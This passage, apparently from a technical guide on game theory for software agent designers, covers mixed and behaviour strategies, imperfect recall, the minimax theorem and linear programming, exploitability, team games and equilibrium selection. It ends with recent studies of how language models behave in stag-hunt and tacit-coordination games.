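Developers often prefer deterministic agents because they are easier to test. An agent acting alone usually loses nothing by being deterministic. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single agent that forgets nothing never has a strict reason to randomise, even if it can't observe everything. But ruling out randomisation can be a serious limitation when other agents are involved. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and an opponent that knows an agent's fixed choice wins every round.

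Deterministic equilibria exist in finite games where every player sees all the earlier moves, such as chess. The designer can find one by choosing the best action at each of the last decisions, treating those actions as given, and working backwards. At each step a single player chooses with nothing left to guess, so a deterministic choice is good enough. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) extend this to some games with hidden moves. They draw an arrow between two decisions whenever the best rule for one depends on the rule used at the other. If the arrows never form a loop, the designer can again solve the decisions one at a time, and a deterministic equilibrium exists. In matching pennies, each player's best choice depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop. A game with a loop can still have a deterministic equilibrium,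 but the designer has to check for it directly.

### Agents that forget their own moves

A mixed strategy draws a whole plan at random before the game. Programs more often use a behaviour strategy, which gives probabilities for the actions in each situation and makes an independent draw each time the agent has to act. This takes far less storage. The bidding agent from the first section, which has ten situations, would need ten probabilities instead of 1,024.

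Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 when the change is harmless. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state his theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that leads to each point in the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that players never forget what they knew or did. To convert a mixed strategy, one calculates how likely the randomly drawn plan is to choose each action in a given situation, given the player's own earlier moves. With perfect recall, the player can tell from the situation what those moves were, so each action has a single probability. Without it, the same situation may follow different earlier moves that require different probabilities.

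Fox and colleagues give an example in which forgetting removes the equilibrium. Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Bob wants the coins to differ. He must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves disagree, he forfeits and loses 1 to Alice.

Let Bob choose heads with probability p in advance and q on the day. If Alice always showed the same side, Bob would pick the other side both times and win, and Alice would want to change. In an equilibrium she must therefore randomise, which she will do only if heads and tails earn her the same. That requires Bob to submit and confirm heads as often as he submits and confirms tails, so pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1. His two moves then agree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. He breaks even on average when they agree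 and loses 1 when they don't, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2. But he could average at least 0 by always choosing the side Alice shows less often, so there is no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

The existence proof fails because Bob's set of best responses is not convex. If Alice randomises evenly, "heads both times" and "tails both times" are both best responses for Bob and give him 0. Under the behaviour strategy halfway between them, Bob tosses a separate coin for each move. This gives him −1/2 because he sometimes forfeits, which cannot happen under either of the original strategies.

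If Bob can toss one coin before the game and use the result for both moves, the game has an equilibrium again, in which he plays heads twice or tails twice with equal probability and Alice randomises evenly. A program can do this by drawing a random number at the start and reading it at every decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out this remedy because it implies a form of memory. Designers can often accept that, since the stored number carries no information about what happened earlier.

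Forgetful agents are more common than one might expect. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but may not store data about that person. A team whose members can't communicate also behaves like one forgetful player, and so does a program running on several machines that must act before receiving each other's messages. Some poker programs, including the first superhuman ones for no-limit Texas hold'em, discard unimportant details of earlier play to represent the current situation more finely. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is computationally hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player forgets. In practice, a designer may first notice the problem in the agent's logs, where its separate decisions contradict each other, as Bob's do when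 he forfeits.

A lone agent that forgets can also have a reason to randomise. Fox and colleagues retell a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about a driver on a road with two identical exits, who can't remember whether he has already passed the first. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he passes both. A driver with a fixed rule either takes the first exit and gets 0 or never exits and gets 1. If he drives on with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which is highest, at 4/3, when c = 2/3. This behaviour strategy does better than any mixed strategy, because choosing one of the two fixed rules at random gives an expected payoff of at most 1.

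### When randomising costs more than a fixed move

In Nash's model, using a mixed strategy does not in itself reduce a player's payoff. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) drops this assumption. Its players choose programs, and the computation needed to run a program can reduce the player's payoff.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives both 0. Each player's payoff is then reduced by 1 if their program always makes the same move, or by 2 if it randomises. If player 1 randomised in an equilibrium, some fixed move would do at least as well against player 2's program before the deduction, because a mixture's payoff is an average of its moves' payoffs. The deduction for the fixed move would also be smaller, so player 1 would switch to it. The same is true of player 2, so neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But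 if both make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and could win by changing its move, so the game has no equilibrium.

The argument rules out an exact equilibrium whenever the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more, even by a billionth of a unit. But if both players randomise evenly, neither can gain more than that extra cost by switching, so when the cost is small, they are close to an equilibrium. A random draw takes very little computation for most software, so the designer can usually ignore the problem unless the stakes are tiny or the agent's source of randomness is slow or expensive.

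Halpern and Pass also describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which randomizing doesn't directly lower a program's payoff, but computation steps after the first 10,000 do. There is still no equilibrium if the programs get their randomness from fair coins, because fair coins can't produce probabilities of exactly 1/3 in a bounded time. A program that makes at most T tosses has 2ᵀ equally likely sequences of results. If it plays rock after m of them, the probability of rock is m / 2ᵀ. For this to equal 1/3, 2ᵀ would have to be divisible by 3, and no power of 2 is.

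Without a time limit, a program can easily play each move with probability exactly one third. It tosses a coin twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails it starts again. It needs fewer than three tosses on average, but no fixed number is certain to be enough. If the program stops after 20 tosses and plays rock when it still has no result, that happens about once in a million games, so an opponent that always plays paper gains about a millionth per game. Halpern and Pass therefore recommend an approximate equilibrium in this case.

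They also show that exact equilibria exist when using randomness doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Their first result covers games in which no computation reduces it. The game must have finitely many types, where a type is the private information a player receives before moving, and the programs' outputs must have bounded length. The payoffs and the probabilities of the types must be computable, which means that a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. Nash's theorem alone doesn't prove this result, because an equilibrium might require probabilities that no program can produce. Nash's own three-player poker game has a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321) / 10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational, so no finite number of coin tosses can give it exactly.

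Halpern and Pass solve this problem in two steps. First, the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients, and a theorem by Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg implies that any such list with a solution in real numbers also has one in computable numbers. Second, to act on a computable probability, the program generates a random binary fraction digit by digit until the digits determine which action's interval contains it. This ends with probability 1, though again with no fixed limit on the number of digits.

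In their second result, running a program may reduce a player's payoff, but picking one at random from a finite set of deterministic programs does not. Each program then counts as a pure strategy whose payoff already includes any reduction from running it, so Nash's theorem applies.

Equilibrium play in long games needs a lot of randomness. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show that it takes n random bits per player over n rounds. An approximate equilibrium with ε = γ exists exactly when both players have at least (1 − γ)n bits. A player with 900 bits for 1,000 rounds is in effect predictable in 100 of them and loses an average of 0.1 per round. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) find that the randomness needed also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in a large class of games,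 including two-player zero-sum games where players have to mix.

Real programs avoid this by using pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. This works if the opponent lacks the computing power to tell the sequence from a random one, which is what cryptographic generators are designed to ensure. Many ordinary generators aren't, and an opponent that has seen enough of their output can predict the rest. A designer whose agent relies on mixing should therefore use a cryptographic generator and keep the seed secret.

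### What randomising means for an agent

In a mixed equilibrium, such as the one in matching pennies, a player has no positive reason to use the probabilities that the equilibrium requires. The two readings in the previous section avoid this puzzle because the probabilities describe either a population or the other players' beliefs.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, proposed a third interpretation. He assumed that each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly and that only that player sees the fluctuations. Each player then almost always has a single best action and takes it, but appears to the others to randomise. Harsanyi's purification theorem shows that, in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such deterministic behaviour as the fluctuations shrink to zero.

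In the example of the two service providers, suppose each agent has a private bonus t for using the fast provider, perhaps because of its location. The agents' bonuses are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −A and A. If the other agent picks the fast provider with probability p, the fast provider is worth 6 − 3p + t and the slow one is worth 2 + 2p, so the agent should choose the fast provider whenever t is greater than 5p − 4. If both agents follow this rule, p must equal the probability that t is greater than 5p − 4, which gives p = (A + 4) / (2A + 5).

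With A = 1, p is about 0.71. With A = 0.1, it is about 0.79, and as A approaches zero, it approaches 4/5, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. The agent never randomizes, because the bonus determines its choice. When A = 0.1, it uses the fast provider if the bonus is above about −0.06 and the slow one otherwise.

A designer can therefore implement a mixed strategy with either a random number generator or a deterministic rule that depends on private information. The deterministic rule needs care because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the players' fluctuations are independent. Two copies of one program that read the same public measurement would compute the same t and always choose the same provider. The designer could detect this by comparing their choices, since independent agents would choose the same provider only about 67 per cent of the time when A = 0.1. Copies that use a random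 number generator have the same problem if they start from the same seed.

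## Solving a two-player zero-sum game

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a fixed average payoff against any opponent, and a computer can find such a strategy quickly. In most other games, an equilibrium strategy is a good choice only if the player expects the others to play their parts of the same equilibrium.

Because the payoffs add up to zero, a table of the row player's payoffs describes the whole game. Let u(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. The column player gets −u(x, y), so it wants to minimize u.

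### The minimax theorem

If the row player has to announce its strategy first, the column player will choose the response that is worst for the row player, so the most the row player can secure is the maximum over x of the minimum over y of u(x, y). A strategy that secures this amount is called a maximin strategy. If the column player announces first, the row player gets the minimum over y of the maximum over x of u(x, y). Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the first amount can't exceed the second. With pure strategies, the two amounts can be far apart. In matching pennies, whoever announces a side first loses, so the first amount is −1 and the second is 1.

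Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that mixed strategies close the gap in every finite game:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = V = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

V is the value of the game. A player can therefore reveal its probabilities without losing anything, as long as it keeps the result of each random draw secret.

*Game Theory, Alive*, a textbook by Anna Karlin and Yuval Peres, proves the minimax theorem geometrically. The proof shows that if no mixed strategy lets the column player hold the row player to an average of λ or less, then the row player has a mixed strategy that averages more than λ against every column strategy.

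1. For each column mixture, list what each row would earn against it, minus λ. Every list has at least one positive entry.
2. Collect these lists, together with every list that is at least as large in all its entries. The collection is closed and convex, and it doesn't contain the list of all zeros.
3. A hyperplane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here this means that there are weights, one for each row, that give every list in the collection a positive weighted sum.
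4. None of the weights is negative, because the collection includes lists with arbitrarily large entries in any position, and a negative weight would make some of their sums negative. Dividing the weights by their total gives a mixed strategy that earns more than λ against every column mixture.

This works for every λ below the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player, so there is no gap. Infinite games can have a gap. In the earlier bidding game, where a bid of exactly 1 counts as an error, neither agent can guarantee itself more than −1, even with mixed strategies.

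### One value, many strategies

Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y, so the row player can't gain by switching to x′. The second holds because y′ is a best response to x′, so the column player can't lower u by switching to y. The other two follow by swapping the two equilibria. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal.

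Every equilibrium gives the row player the same payoff, V. In an equilibrium (x, y), the row player can guarantee at least u(x, y) by playing x, because no response by the column player lowers that payoff. The column player can hold the row player to at most u(x, y) by playing y, because no response by the row player raises it. These two bounds together give u(x, y) = V.

The chain also shows that strategies from different equilibria can be combined to form another equilibrium. Against y, x′ earns as much as the best response x does. Against x′, y limits the row player to the same payoff as the best response y′ does. So (x′, y) is an equilibrium too. Two designers can therefore solve the same game with different software and get different strategies that are both correct.

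Players often have more than one equilibrium strategy, even though the equilibrium payoff is unique. In an exercise from *Game Theory, Alive*, the row player has three actions. The first earns 3 against left and 0 against right, the second earns 0 against left and 3 against right, and the third earns 2 either way. The row player should always choose the third. The column player can hold the row player to 2 by playing left with any probability q between 1/3 and 2/3, because the first action then earns an average of 3q and the second 3(1 − q), both at most 2. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, all with the value 2.

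The guarantee holds whatever the opponent wants and whether or not the opponent is rational, because a maximin strategy is calculated from the agent's own payoffs and accounts for every possible response. In the earlier version of matching pennies, the designer who misjudged the opponent's payoffs would have found the even mixture from the agent's payoffs alone. An agent in a general-sum game can calculate a guaranteed payoff in the same way, as a later section explains, but it may be much less than the agent could get in an equilibrium.

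### A worked example

The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the negatives of these.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | −2 | 1 |

The first step is to check for an equilibrium in pure strategies. The row player can guarantee −1 by choosing Up, and the column player can limit its loss to 1 by choosing Right. These amounts differ, so there is no such equilibrium and both players have to randomise.

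If the row player chooses Up with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. The first payoff rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives p = 3/7, and the row player then expects 1/7 against either column.

If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Up earns the row player 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and Down earns −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q. Both equal 1/7 when q = 2/7. The row player can guarantee 1/7 and the column player can prevent it from getting more, so the value of the game is 1/7. Because this value is an average, the row player may still lose 2 in a single round.

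Making the payoffs equal does not always give the best strategy. Suppose Up earns 2 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down earns 1 and 0. Choosing Up half the time makes the row player's payoff 1.5 against either column, but always choosing Up guarantees 2. The same calculation for the column player gives q = 3/2 as the probability of Left, which is impossible. An impossible probability means that at least one player shouldn't mix. In larger games it is harder to see which actions the players should mix, but a linear program can find them.

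### The linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let aᵢⱼ be the row player's payoff from row i against column j, and let xᵢ be the probability of row i. A maximin strategy solves this program:

- Maximise v.
- For every column j, require x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v.
- Require x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

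The constraints require the strategy to earn at least v against each of the opponent's pure strategies. It then earns at least v against every mixture of them, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the pure strategies. In the worked example, the program is to maximise v subject to 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ v and −x₁ + x₂ ≥ v, where x₁ and x₂ are probabilities that add up to 1.

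The column player solves the mirror-image program, minimising w subject to every row earning at most w. Von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that each program is the other's dual, so their optimal values are equal by the strong duality theorem, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem.

Duality also lets the designer check a solver's answer. If a row strategy guarantees v and a column strategy limits the row player to w, the value of the game lies between v and w. In the worked example, v is 0 and w is 1 if both players mix evenly. With the strategies calculated above, both are 1/7, which proves that neither player can do better. The check only requires multiplying the strategies by the payoff table, so the designer doesn't have to trust the solver.

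George Dantzig visited von Neumann in October 1947 to describe his new subject, linear programming. Von Neumann responded by lecturing him for an hour and a half on its duality theory, and conjectured that linear programs and zero-sum games were the same problem. Dantzig published a conversion from linear programs to games in 1951, but von Stengel points out that it doesn't cover every case. Ilan Adler and others later handled the missing cases.

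In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The method starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain a solution. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Each step shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion. When the payoffs have a limited number of digits, the search never has to go below a certain volume, so it ends after a predictable number of steps.

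With this method, payoffs with more digits can require more steps. Whether an algorithm could avoid this was a famous open problem. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs …* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2025) solved a special case. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an algorithm for all linear programs on 24 November 2026. The number of arithmetic operations this algorithm needs depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

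Many solvers use the older simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. OpenAI also proved that some regions have corners too far apart for any such walk to take polynomial time. Huiberts argues in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this hardly matters in practice, because the smallest region in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real solvers don't follow the textbook method exactly. For example, they change the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time.

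The size of the table is a more serious problem. The program has a variable for each of the agent's pure strategies and a constraint for each of the opponent's. A pure strategy is a complete plan, so an agent with two actions in each of 30 situations has more than a billion of them. A later section covers ways around this.

Solving each situation separately can give a bad strategy. In an example from *Game Theory, Alive*, a fair coin decides which payoffs apply. The row player sees the coin and moves first, and the column player then sees the move but not the coin.

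| | Heads, Left | Heads, Right | Tails, Left | Tails, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Down** | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Up is better after heads whatever the column player does, and Down is better after tails. But if the row player follows this rule, its move reveals the coin. The column player then answers Up with Right and Down with Left, and the row player averages (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If the row player ignores the coin and always chooses Down, it averages 5 against either column. An agent whose opponents can see its moves should therefore use a strategy calculated for the whole game.

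Storing a strategy is easier than finding one. The same textbook describes a result by Richard Lipton and Neal Young for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the opponent has n actions, the agent can come within ε of the value by choosing at random from a suitable list of about ln n / (2ε²) of its own actions, with repeats allowed. If the opponent has a million actions, a list of 2,764 is enough for ε = 0.05.

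### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its expected payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response. For a row strategy x, this is V minus the minimum over y of u(x, y). It is zero for a maximin strategy and positive for any other.

Suppose the row player in the worked example chooses Up half the time. It earns 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 against Left and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 against Right. Its worst case is 0 and the value of the game is 1/7, so its exploitability is 1/7, or about 0.14 per round.

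The correct probability of Up, p, is 3/7, or about 0.429. Rounding it to 0.43 gives an exploitability of about 0.003, but 0.42 gives about 0.043, mostly because 0.42 is further from 3/7. The direction of the error also matters. Setting p too low raises exploitability 2.5 times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, because the payoff against Left changes by 5 for each unit of p and the payoff against Right by only 2.

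Testing the agent against the column player's equilibrium strategy would not reveal this weakness, because Up and Down both earn 1/7 against that strategy, and so does the even mixture. The designer has to test the agent against an opponent that best responds to it, which here means one that always chooses Right.

Published exploitability figures can't always be compared directly, because papers define the term differently. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two players' shortfalls, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages them. If both players mix evenly in the worked example, the row player's shortfall is 1/7 and the column player's is 6/7. The column player's is that large because Up earns 1 against an even mixture of columns. The sum is 1 and the average is 0.5, and a reader can't tell from either figure that the row player's strategy is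 much better than the column player's.

The designer can calculate the sum without knowing the value, which cancels out, leaving what the row player's best response would earn against y plus what the column player's would earn against x. But finding an exact best response requires going through the whole game, which is impossible for the largest games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Designers can instead train an opponent to attack the agent, but it may miss the best attack, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the exploitability.

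### Playing against a weak opponent

An equilibrium strategy may gain little or nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In the worked example, the row player's equilibrium strategy earns 1/7 per round against either column. If the opponent makes the mistake of always choosing Left, the row player could earn 3 per round by always choosing Up, but the equilibrium strategy still earns 1/7.

More generally, an opponent loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy by mixing its own equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions. It loses only by using an action that does worse than these against that strategy. *Game Theory, Alive* gives the example of a game called Plus One, in which each player writes down a whole number from 1 to n. If the numbers differ by one, the player with the higher number wins 1. If they differ by more, the player with the higher number loses 2. The equilibrium strategy chooses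 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against it, an opponent that writes 1, 2 or 3 breaks even on average, one that writes 4 loses an average of 1.25, and one that writes any higher number loses 2.

How much an equilibrium agent earns from weak opponents therefore depends on how many ways they can make mistakes that lower their payoff against it. Poker has many such mistakes, so the poker programs covered in a later section can beat people without studying their habits. In a game like matching pennies, an agent must depart from equilibrium to earn more than the game's value, which makes it exploitable.

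### More than two players

The guarantee fails when a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Any two-player game, zero-sum or not, can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The first two players face the same choices and payoffs as before, so the equilibria are those of the original game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a fictitious player of this kind in their 1944 book.

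In the earlier game with fast and slow service providers, for example, the bystander gets −10 in both equilibria where the agents choose different providers. Agent 1 gets 6 in the first and 4 in the second, so the game has no single value for agent 1. If agent 1 follows the first equilibrium and agent 2 follows the second, both choose the fast provider, which isn't an equilibrium. Each then gets 3, half of what agent 1 would get in the first equilibrium.

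The second step in the earlier chain of inequalities fails when there are three players. With two players, if the column player can't gain by switching, the row player can't lose from that switch. With three, the column player may avoid a switch because it would lose money, even though the row player would lose money too and the third player would collect everything they lost.

Part of the theory of two-player zero-sum games extends to some games with many players. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, but must use the same strategy in all of them. *ApproxED* (2023) cites a proof by Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis that a version of the minimax theorem holds when all the payoffs in such a game add up to a constant. Linear programming can then find an equilibrium efficiently. A player's payoff can still differ between equilibria,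 because another player who is indifferent between two actions may shift payoff from one opponent to another by switching between them.

A conflict between two teams is a two-player game if the members of each team can communicate freely. If they can't, the minimax theorem can fail, as Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the adversary if the teammates match and the adversary chooses the other side. Otherwise nobody wins anything.

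If the teammates randomise separately, the best they can guarantee is 1/4, by each tossing a fair coin. But if the adversary has to announce its probabilities first, it can't hold them below 1/2, because they can both pick the side it is less likely to choose. The team gets nothing in some equilibria, such as the one in which all three players always choose heads, where neither teammate can help by switching alone.

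Finding an equilibrium is also much harder in zero-sum games between teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two players on each side, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as in general-sum games.

A designer who controls a whole team can often avoid these problems by giving its members a shared random number that the adversary doesn't know. In the example, the teammates would use it to choose both heads or both tails with equal probability, and win 1/2 on average whatever the adversary does.

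## Choosing among several equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can use whichever equilibrium the solver finds, because all equilibria have the same payoff and a strategy from one is also a best response to the opponent's strategy from another. In a general-sum game, equilibria can differ in payoff, and a strategy from one may do badly against a strategy from another.

Suppose two agents need to use the same data format. If both use format A, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1. If both use format B, the payoffs are reversed, and if their formats differ, both get 0. There is one equilibrium where both use A and another where both use B. But if each agent follows the equilibrium it prefers, agent 1 uses A, agent 2 uses B, and both get 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. They then match only 4/9 of the time and average 2/3 each,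 less than the 1 that an agent gets when both use the other's favourite. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, uses this game, the Battle of the Sexes, to show that players may have no reason, based on the payoffs, to expect one equilibrium over another.

Having several equilibria also creates a problem for Nash's requirement that a rational prediction be unique. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) points out that to meet it, some further theory would have to select one equilibrium in each game.

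### The stag hunt

Players may fail to reach the best equilibrium even when they agree on which one it is. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. There is one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. In the third, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and gets an average payoff of 3.

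The mixed equilibrium is a poor target. Its expected payoff is no higher than that of hunting hare, and any change in a hunter's belief about what the other will do gives that hunter a reason to abandon the mixture. Making stag more valuable also lowers the equilibrium probability of hunting it. If a shared stag were worth 6 to each hunter instead of 4, that probability would fall to 1/2, because that would be enough to keep the other hunter indifferent.

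The other two equilibria each have something in their favour:

- Both hunting stag is payoff-dominant, which means that it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and gives some player more.
- Both hunting hare is risk-dominant. To compare two equilibria of a two-by-two game, multiply the amounts that the players would each lose by departing from it alone. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, and the larger product wins. In a symmetric game, this amounts to asking which action is better against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Here hare earns 3 and stag earns 2.

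*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) extends risk dominance to games with more actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player thinks the others will play their equilibrium actions with probability at least p. Hunting stag is 3/4-dominant and hunting hare is 1/4-dominant, so players need much less trust in each other to hunt hare.

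Wilson proved that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, so a designer whose search finds exactly two has probably missed one. Van Damme describes the stronger result that, outside the same exceptional cases, a game with k equilibria in pure strategies has at least k − 1 in mixed strategies.

A game can have a very large number of equilibria. If two agents each choose one of n options and earn 1 for matching, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for ten options. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) reports that Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no typical two-player game with n actions each could have more. Bernhard von Stengel soon found games with more than 2.414ⁿ / √n equilibria for large n. Listing and comparing every equilibrium is therefore practical only in small games.

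### Theories that select one equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general selection theory in a 1988 book. It gives priority to a payoff-dominant equilibrium where there is one and otherwise relies on risk dominance, which it extends to larger games with a "tracing procedure". The players begin with a guess about what the others will do and choose best responses to it. The procedure then gradually shifts weight from the guess to the others' actual choices, until only those choices count and the players are at an equilibrium.

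In the stag hunt, a hunter who considers every probability of the other hunting stag equally likely will prefer stag for a quarter of them, so the starting guess is that the other hunts stag with probability 1/4. Both hunters' best response to this guess is hare. Shifting weight from the guess to these responses makes stag less attractive, so the procedure ends with both hunting hare. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless chose stag, because they put payoff dominance first. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) drops that priority. Harsanyi measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimated a theoretical probability for each equilibrium from these incentives, and selected the most probable one.

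A published theory of this kind gives every designer the same answer, but it helps only if the other players use it too. Even its inventors didn't settle on one answer for the stag hunt. A theory that treats interchangeable players alike can't favour either agent in the data-format game, which leaves only the mixed equilibrium and its payoff of 2/3. People don't reliably follow the theory. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-by-two experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half the subjects chose the corresponding action.

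A better argument for expecting risk dominance doesn't require anyone to adopt a theory. Suppose the payoff from hare, x, varies widely from day to day, and each hunter measures it with a small independent error. If x is above 4, hare is better whatever the other does. A hunter who measures exactly 4 thinks the other is about as likely to have a higher measurement as a lower one. The other hunts hare after any higher measurement, and so at least about half the time. Stag is then worth at most about 2, so the first hunter chooses hare. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower measurements, and so on down to about 2. On a day when x is 3, both hunt hare because they lack common knowledge of the payoffs, even though each knows them almost exactly and both would prefer to share a stag. Shin and colleagues give general conditions under which this lack of common knowledge leaves only one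 equilibrium.

The designer's choice of training method can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, in large populations, sufficiently risk-averse learners reach the equilibrium with the better worst case, while sufficiently risk-seeking learners reach the payoff-dominant one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same pattern in a repeated stag hunt where hare was worth 2. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned team returns near 60, against about 20 for the most risk-averse. When the experimenters made the partner's behaviour noisy, the stag hunters lost much more of their earnings than the others did. With these payoffs, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other in a single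 round, so the learners' attitude to risk could easily determine which one they learn.

Language models may not follow any of these theories. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses them as reference points but notes that they don't establish how such models form beliefs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave pairs of agents a choice between doing their own work and paying to look up a danger in the partner's task. When a lookup costs 0.10, each agent gets 0.55 if both look and 0.35 if neither does. If only one looks, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. This is a demanding stag hunt, because looking is the better choice only if the partner looks with probability above 0.90.

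At a cost of 0.15, an agent that cares only about its own payoff gains nothing by looking, even if its partner is certain to look. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still looked 98.9 per cent of the time at that cost, and 70 per cent of the time at 0.30, where both looking and both working give the same payoff. Its choices seem to have followed the pair's joint payoff more than the equilibrium condition. Anthropic's Fable 5 looked only 5.6 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15. If these two models were paired and kept looking at these rates, Sol would usually bear the cost of a lookup and get nothing in return.

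### Focal points and conventions

People often coordinate on an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If two people win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, many say 1, 50 or 100. A convention, such as driving on the left, works in a similar way but depends on past practice or a published rule. A convention needs no enforcement if it specifies an equilibrium, but it fails when the agents don't share it.

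Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

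More reasoning didn't improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Two such agents would choose differently if they saw the same options in different orders, so a designer should sort the options by a fixed rule first. Models from the same family coordinated better, so testing an agent only with models from its own family will overstate how well it coordinates with others.

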